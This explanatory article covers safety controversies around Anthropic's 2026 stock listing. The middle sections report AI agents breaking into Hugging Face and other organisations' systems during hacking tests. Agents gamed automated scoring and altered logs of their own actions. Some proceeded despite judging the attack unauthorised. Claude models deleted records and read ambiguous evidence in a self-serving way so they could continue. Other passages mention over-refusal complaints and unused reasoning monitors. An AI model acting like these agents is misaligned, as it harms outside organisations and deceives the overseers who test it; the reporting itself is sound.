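# Safety controversies around Anthropic's stock market listing, September 2026

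## June to early September 2026: a company founded on safety prepares to sell shares

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the Claude family of models. In 2026 it held an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and on November 19 its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. While it was preparing the sale, the press reported several events that raised concerns about AI safety. In July, agents from its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the public learned that the company runs a biology laboratory. News reports mentioned these events alongside the coming listing. The news site Axios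 reported on September 14 that the uproar would not slow the listing.

In June, within days of Anthropic's first filing, critics were already pointing to the tension between the share sale and the company's stated mission.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were worried about OpenAI's direction, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Anthropic is one of a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found in the incorporation papers that the 2021 version of that purpose committed the company to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and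 technological improvement", and that later versions replaced that phrase with "long term benefit".

This legal form mainly gives directors discretion. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, lets its board balance stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law does not fix how much weight safety must get. An Anthropic speaker at Stanford University, transcribed in STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), said that if the company were unsure a future "Claude 7" was safe enough, it would hold the model back, and unhappy shareholders would be less of an obstacle than at an ordinary corporation. The speaker added that the arrangement was not perfect. A second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake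 in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the founders' view that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Nearly every defence of the share sale in 2026 relied on this view.

### How a US listing works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register the sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), typically on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts, ownership and risks for potential buyers.

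The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) lets any company submit a draft registration statement for nonpublic review, an option that only smaller companies had before. The SEC's staff read the draft and comment on missing, unclear or contradictory disclosure, and the company revises it, often several times. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* says that the staff do not judge whether an IPO is a good investment, and that the company and those who help it prepare the documents are responsible for accurate disclosure. SAN's report that the SEC still had to "approve the funding" therefore overstated the agency's role. No step of the process tests whether Anthropic's products are dangerous. The staff consider a danger only as something the company may have to disclose to investors.

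While the draft is still secret, the company can talk to large investors. The National Law Review's *SEC Adopts New Rule Allowing All Issuers to Test the Waters* describes the 2019 rule that lets any company sound out big institutions before or after it files. Small investors don't get these meetings and have to wait for the public prospectus.

That prospectus must be public at least 15 days before the road show, in which senior managers pitch the shares to investors. The rule still applied in May 2026, though members of an SEC committee were discussing whether to shorten or abolish the wait, according to the law firm Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026). During the road show the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask clients how many shares they would buy and at what price. The SEC then declares the registration effective, the company and its banks set the price,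 and trading begins. Pricing and closing typically fall within two weeks of the start of the road show, according to Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2022), another law firm's guide.

On the first day of trading, usually only the shares sold in the IPO change hands. Founders, early investors and employees have generally signed agreements not to sell for a set period, typically 180 days. Employees may also have to wait for their shares to vest, or become their own, because technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years. A listing gives staff a market in which to sell vested shares, and gives those with unvested shares a reason to stay. When mutual funds and other large investors were about to meet Anthropic in July, The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* predicted that they would ask when existing shareholders could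 sell.

### From the June filing to the August meetings

On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. That included $15 billion that large cloud computing companies had already committed. The company said it would spend the money on safety research, computing capacity and products. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, and OpenAI's most recent valuation, from March, was $852 billion.

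Four days later, on June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had started the IPO process by confidentially submitting a draft Form S-1. This gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. It had not set the number of shares or the price, and the sale would depend on market conditions. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) reported that analysts at the brokerage Wedbush saw a race to go public among Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company.

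Bloomberg reported the next day that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs would lead the sale, with JPMorgan Chase also working on it, and that the company was considering a listing as early as October, according to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. October remained the most common guess all summer, but the expected sums grew. In mid-August, several of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, compared this with SpaceX's record of $1.77 trillion in June. A week later, Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic expected to raise at least as much as the $75 billion SpaceX had initially raised, and that the public filing could come by the end of August (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s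 record IPO size or top it*, 2026). By then, bankers were mentioning more than $100 billion to potential investors, according to a New York Times report cited in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*. All these figures came from unnamed people, and the company was not bound by them.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was above $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, and by one adjusted measure the company made an operating profit that quarter. But The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025, about five times the loss of the year before. Computing was a large part of the expense. SpaceX's IPO papers had revealed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips, under a contract that ran to May 2029 and that either side could end with 90 days'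 notice.

In August, a month before the September alarms, Anthropic's executives were meeting potential investors. The Wall Street Journal reported on the meetings in an article carried by The Currency as *Anthropic tries to shore up investor confidence ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Investors were uneasy about cheap Chinese models, relations with the Trump administration and local opposition to data centres. On the Chinese competition, the company answered that most customers want the best model available, so it would keep building the best. It also told investors that its growing work in healthcare and biology would ease the wider public backlash against AI, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*.

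Investors also knew about the company's quarrel with the US government. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, which The Next Web called the most significant cloud over the IPO. In June, the company took its two newest models offline in response to an export order from the Commerce Department. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether a valuation near $1 trillion accounted for the government's willingness to switch off the flagship product overnight.

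### Asking for limits while raising capital

On June 4, three days after the filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. Favaro and Clark wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

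Their evidence came largely from inside the company. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they said this almost certainly overstated the real gain because it measures lines of code, not quality. A recurring test measures how much Claude can speed up the training code for a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

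In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

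Anthropic was worried about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not want. Anthropic argued that if models build their successors, such faults could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control. The paper therefore called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

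Some coverage presented this as a demand for an immediate halt. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported in its headline that the company was urging a global pause. Anthropic had asked for something narrower, a pause in which well-resourced labs in several countries would stop under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. If systems for verifying this existed, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause too. It wrote that a lab pausing alone would only change who was in front.

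Later in June, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules that governments could enact sooner, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of American aircraft. Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Under Amodei's plan, independent testers would examine every model above a certain threshold of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it. While preparing to sell shares, the company was asking Congress for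 a law that would have let a federal agency stop it from selling its main product.

Critics immediately accused Anthropic of inconsistency. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that the company compared its technology to nuclear weapons and then raced ahead anyway. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that Anthropic did not want a pause and that its talk of one was rhetoric for the coming IPO. Nolan reported the suspicion that the warning was meant to stir up excitement before the share sale. Nolan also noted that in February the company had dropped a central safety pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had said then that stopping alone while competitors pressed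 on "wouldn't actually help anyone". *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in China, also remarked on how close the warning came to the share sale.

The timing is weak evidence of a motive. Some of the paper's data ran to May 2026, so the paper could hardly have appeared much earlier. Anthropic has also warned about AI since its founding, so it will have published some warning close to any given date. The paper's content gives the critics stronger support. Its figures are meant to show how fast the danger is approaching, but they also show prospective investors how good the product is. And the offer to pause required nothing of Anthropic in the near term, because the verification it depended on did not exist. Anthropic noted that comparable arms-control arrangements took decades to build, and that training runs are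 far easier to hide than missile silos. But a company that sincerely believed a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful rivals would have set the same conditions, so the offer fits Marcus's reading and the company's own equally well.

Anthropic's reply was about money. On the day the paper came out, Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training and running models carries "a really big upfront cost" and that companies at the frontier would need access to capital, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. The public market was "very well suited to that", she added, in an interview that R&D World quoted. She was plainly right about the size of the costs. The SpaceX contract alone came to $15 billion a year, almost a quarter of what the company had raised in May.

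That explains why a frontier lab sells shares, but not why a company so worried about the frontier should stay there. Anthropic's case for staying relies on its founders' older premise that having a careful lab at the frontier makes the whole field safer. The IPO helps pay for safety if that premise is true; otherwise it funds one more competitor in the race. Nothing published in June settled the matter. The February change makes the premise harder to defend, because it made Anthropic's restraint depend more on what its rivals do, which makes that restraint less likely to lead them to follow.

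SAN also suggested that an IPO would force the company to choose between its present mission and its shareholders. That is too strong, since a public benefit corporation can keep that status after listing, as the insurer Lemonade did in 2020. SAN also imagined a more plausible scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot, analysts call Anthropic slow and too safe, and the quarterly calls turn hostile. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the filing, warned that the company's legal duty to its mission could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

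The August pitch is slightly at odds with the June essay. In the essay, Dario Amodei rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern was democratic accountability working as it should. Two months later, if the Journal's unnamed sources were right, his company was presenting its medical work to investors as a way to improve public opinion. The two positions can be reconciled, since the essay also named biomedicine as the likely source of AI's greatest humanitarian benefits. But curing disease does not reduce the risk of a cyberattack, and in June he had attributed the public's worry to the risks.

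### The releases of early September

On September 1 OpenAI said it would soon broadly release a model called Astra. It said Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. It warned customers that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, meanwhile, released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models, with changes that addressed customers' complaints about cost, data storage and refusals of reasonable requests. Some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and the company had also cut interventions on medical and biological questions.

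The next day Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* compared the two companies. OpenAI sounded sober, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just published an essay predicting that more AI systems would escape human control. Anthropic, which had the reputation for caution, sounded friendlier to business. Axios attributed the contrast to the fact that both companies had to balance persuading investors that they were growing fast with persuading governments that they were being prudent.

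The approaching IPO may have influenced Anthropic's tone, but the comparison is weak evidence that it did. OpenAI was also planning a share sale, though a later one. Fewer interventions can mean weaker safeguards or more accurate ones, and the percentages do not show which. Customers had also been complaining about refusals, which is reason enough to adjust a product even without an IPO.

Axios also reported that Anthropic could publish its prospectus as soon as the following week. Under the 15-day rule, Anthropic could then have started its road show on about September 23 at the earliest and, at the usual pace, priced its shares in the first week of October.

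## July and August 2026: OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, and lab staff ask for a way to slow down

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the online hub for AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models were not involved, and OpenAI admitted responsibility seven weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. But the breach led Anthropic to discover similar incidents of its own, and it gave new force to the idea of slowing AI development.

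### The breach and the two companies' responses

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose model it used. The agents had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customer or partner data.

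The company fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the intrusion. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking abilities, for which it had reduced their usual safeguards.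 It called the incident "unprecedented". The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI shut down the research model, tightened controls in ways that slowed its research, and brought in outside investigators.

OpenAI's fuller report, on August 26, described a larger breach. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also reached systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

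The report also showed that OpenAI had missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the breach a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred". By then, fifteen state attorneys general had written to the company to demand more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

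### The dispute over "rogue"

Headlines in July described an AI agent that had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and did not imply malicious goals. He said breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

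Others focused on why OpenAI had failed to contain the test. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, said that such testing was normal and had gone on for years, but that the models were now capable enough that a failed test could damage real systems.

All of them spoke in July, when few details were available. In August, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a review that OpenAI had commissioned, covering July 7 to 13. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini's account of the review, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to the test. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that it would accept answers they got by cheating. Some altered the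 records of their own actions.

These findings support Woodward on motive, since the agents' original aim was to pass a test. But they count against his claim that the agents simply did what OpenAI had asked. In some of the fragments of written reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Other agents refused to take part. Hobbhahn's narrower use of "rogue" fits this evidence better. The evidence also supports the charge of poor containment, because OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

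The word "rogue" was still in use after the argument ended. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, appeared at a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI". His written evidence is *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs, starting on July 23. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

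In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. It assessed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned.

In the incident that Anthropic had judged the most damaging in July, Claude downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems, and Claude got into a security company's database. A third model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations but stopped when it concluded that they were real. The January incident also involved break-ins at real organisations, though Anthropic did not at first consider it worse than the others. Anthropic told everyone affected.

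Anthropic's September assessment was harsher than its July one. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the most worrying incident and made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said.

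Anthropic still said its case differed from OpenAI's because each Claude model had worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and not tried to hide its actions. It thought similar incidents were unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three it had studied in depth. But its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

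This was mixed evidence for investors who had heard that Anthropic was the careful lab. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, published what it found and corrected its own first account, all while preparing a share sale. But it began looking only after a rival's public embarrassment, and its first search missed a case.

On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which researchers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Axios reported that Meta had also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing.

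### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development or release of frontier models, either by one company alone or by several in agreement. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were especially worried that recursive self-improvement could move faster than humans can understand or control.

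The statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted a pause to be possible later but did not want one yet.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The count soon reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). Dario Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape its wording.

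The signatories argued mainly that competition stops any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to a puzzle from game theory. If every lab slows down, all of them are safer, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and still faces the danger they create. So each lab has a reason to keep going whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. An agreement could change this, but only if each lab could check that the others were keeping to it, which is why the signatories asked for tools and a government's help. Favaro and Clark had made much the same case for Anthropic in June.

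Yet OpenAI did slow down on its own that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Its safety policy required a pause in response to that evidence. Anthropic had paused work too, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It froze changes to its training environments for a month in April, and halted its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents.

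Both companies slowed down on their own for a few weeks, so the claim that no lab can slow down alone is false if taken literally. By September 1, OpenAI was already promising a broad release of Astra. The claim is more plausible for a stop of many months, which no lab had tried and which would give rivals time to overtake. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unchecked AI development, told Axios that humans would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). He called on governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

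The labs could also resolve the dilemma by making an agreement among themselves, without waiting for the federal government. On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on them to do so immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

China is a harder problem because an agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. That summer, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance. Some industry leaders also disagreed that restraint was the answer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open models help defenders, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw wide access to AI as protection against control by a few companies and governments (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*).

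Amodei's signature did not commit Anthropic to anything before the listing, because the tools did not exist. But the company became more insistent over the summer. In June it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. On August 31 it wrote that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible".

### Why a rival's breach entered coverage of the listing

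The press had grounds to mention OpenAI's breach in articles about Anthropic's listing. Once Anthropic and Meta had made their own disclosures, the breach looked like an example of a problem that all the leading labs shared. The subpoena from Alabama showed what legal trouble such an incident could bring, and a prospectus has to warn investors about risks of that kind. The breach is still little evidence of how Anthropic runs its own tests, and Anthropic's four incidents are much better evidence.

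The breach had also made a slowdown a practical question for investors. Anthropic's backers were hoping for a $2 trillion valuation, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. But its chief executive had just signed a statement asking for a way to slow the whole industry. Axios listed the money at stake among the main obstacles to a slowdown, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI.

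Events in September brought the July breach back into the news. Coxon mentioned recent cyber incidents when resigning, Anthropic's assessment came out the next day, and Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers soon afterwards. Investors were waiting for the prospectus throughout this period.

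## September 8: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

On the evening of Tuesday, September 8, while investors were waiting for Anthropic's prospectus, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from the company that day. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. By the next day, his first post had more than 100 million views.

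Coxon is British, was 27 when he resigned, and had studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects, including the model GPT-4o, before moving to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He did pretraining research at both companies. Pretraining is the first big stage in making a language model. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the training software adjusts it slightly after each batch of predictions. A model gains most of its knowledge and general ability this way. Researchers choose the data, design the model and decide how to allocate computing power, often after testing their ideas on smaller models. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work as an agent.

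Coxon had therefore spent his career making models more capable rather than safer. In an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, TIME pointed out that many of the best-known researchers to leave the labs with public warnings had worked on safety. Coxon's background gave him a close view of how fast the models were improving, but less authority on whether anyone could control them.

### Seven posts and a round of interviews

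Coxon had already spoken to the Wall Street Journal, and the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted the interview. The Journal published it 18 minutes before he began posting, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). He then published seven posts in a row. He talked to Axios on Wednesday and also gave interviews to WIRED and TIME. He did not answer messages from the Associated Press (AP).

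The view count had reached 86 million by Wednesday morning, according to Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Axios reported more than 115 million later that day. The count passed 150 million by Thursday afternoon, and on Sunday, September 13, paddo counted 169 million views and 790,000 likes. These figures can include several views by the same person, so they don't support the AP's report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

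### The argument of the posts

Coxon's posts combined forecasts and proposals with testimony about what he had heard at work. The first accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and the posts that followed gave his reasons. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Coxon began his post by predicting that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and gain real power and resources. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the post. As evidence, he wrote that everyone had watched the progress in these areas and that it was not slowing down. He told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He told TIME he had concluded that progress was speeding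 up and was not under control, and that no single breakthrough had changed his mind.

OpenAI provided new evidence for the first of those conclusions on the day Coxon resigned, when it briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. But fast progress does not by itself show that systems able to hack anything will arrive soon, or that people will lose control of them by the end of 2027. Those predictions are extrapolations, and having worked in pretraining does not make Coxon a reliable judge of when they will happen.

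The claim that spread furthest was Coxon's statement that people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about what they believe, so it can be true even if they are mistaken. It is also vague, because "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%. Coxon gave no probability and did not say how many of his colleagues held this view. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that a researcher who puts the risk at 10% may mainly be expressing deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while most people hear a risk they would never accept from a plane or a drug.

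A 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cited, provides some evidence on these beliefs. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. However, the survey covered the wider field, not just the leading labs, and those questions did not specify a 2030 deadline. Several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him, which more directly supports what he said about the company.

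In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but admit to fear in private. This is also testimony, and outsiders can't check it because he named nobody. It fits awkwardly with his later reply to the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had accused him of "doomer posting". He said through TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since anyone could look up what the chief executives had said in public. Dario Amodei, for example, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Perhaps executives admit the danger publicly in general terms and keep their worst fears private, in which case the gap between their public and private statements is smaller than Coxon's post suggests.

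Coxon's fourth post was about why the companies keep going. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Anthropic has said much the same. Its founders argued from the start that a careful lab has to be at the frontier, and Jared Kaplan said in February that stopping alone would help nobody. Coxon had joined a company that openly gave this reason for racing, and he no longer found it good enough.

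Coxon made a sharper criticism to Axios, saying that inside the company there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If that is right, Anthropic's case for racing fails, because it depends on rivals being as careless as Anthropic thinks. Coxon offered no examples, however, and the fear of OpenAI was easier to defend in September than in the spring, given what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face.

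In his fifth post, about who should decide, Coxon wrote that the "endgame", which the Journal said was colleagues' term for the approach to self-improving models, "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He told the Journal that Anthropic's staff used a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss how powerful their models were becoming. He found it "kind of insane" that this was happening on engineers' laptops in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. His objection would apply even if Anthropic made no mistakes, because the company would still be making a decision for everyone else that nobody had authorised it to make.

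In the sixth post he suggested that preventing a catastrophe might require costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That went well beyond "Pacing the Frontier", which Coxon had also signed and which asked only for the tools to make a slowdown possible. He told the Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. His proposal did not specify who would impose the ban, how long it would last or how anyone would detect cheating. TechSpot (2026) doubted that any AI company would agree to one. A government could impose a ban without their agreement, but an American ban would leave the Chinese labs free to carry on.

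In the last post, Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He urged them to "call for different conditions" rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

### What Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of

Coxon qualified his charge the day after he resigned, saying in the interview published as Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what would come next. He said a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He had also told the Journal that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, and that he had moved there from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety.

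This makes the line "Neither company is acting responsibly" narrower than it looks. Coxon was accusing Anthropic of taking part in the race at all, not of breaking a particular promise or ignoring a particular warning. That accusation is serious enough for a reader who thinks the race itself is reckless, but it gives a regulator or an investor looking for misconduct nothing to investigate.

His limit also covers only the months he spent at the company. In February, before he arrived, Anthropic dropped a central safety pledge because of its competitors. That case of competition loosening a safety commitment is better documented than anything Coxon described. The incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems are less clear evidence of corner-cutting, since the configuration mistake behind them may not have resulted from haste.

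Coxon blamed this pressure on competition among the labs, including Chinese ones, not on shareholders, so his argument would still apply if Anthropic stayed private. The Journal and Nolan both mentioned the coming IPO in their reports on his resignation, and Nolan added that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose their risks, "perhaps existential ones", in their prospectuses. That link between the IPO and safety comes from securities law, not from Coxon's argument. The IPO matters to his argument mainly because it would give Anthropic more money to compete with the other labs.

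### The shares and the joining date

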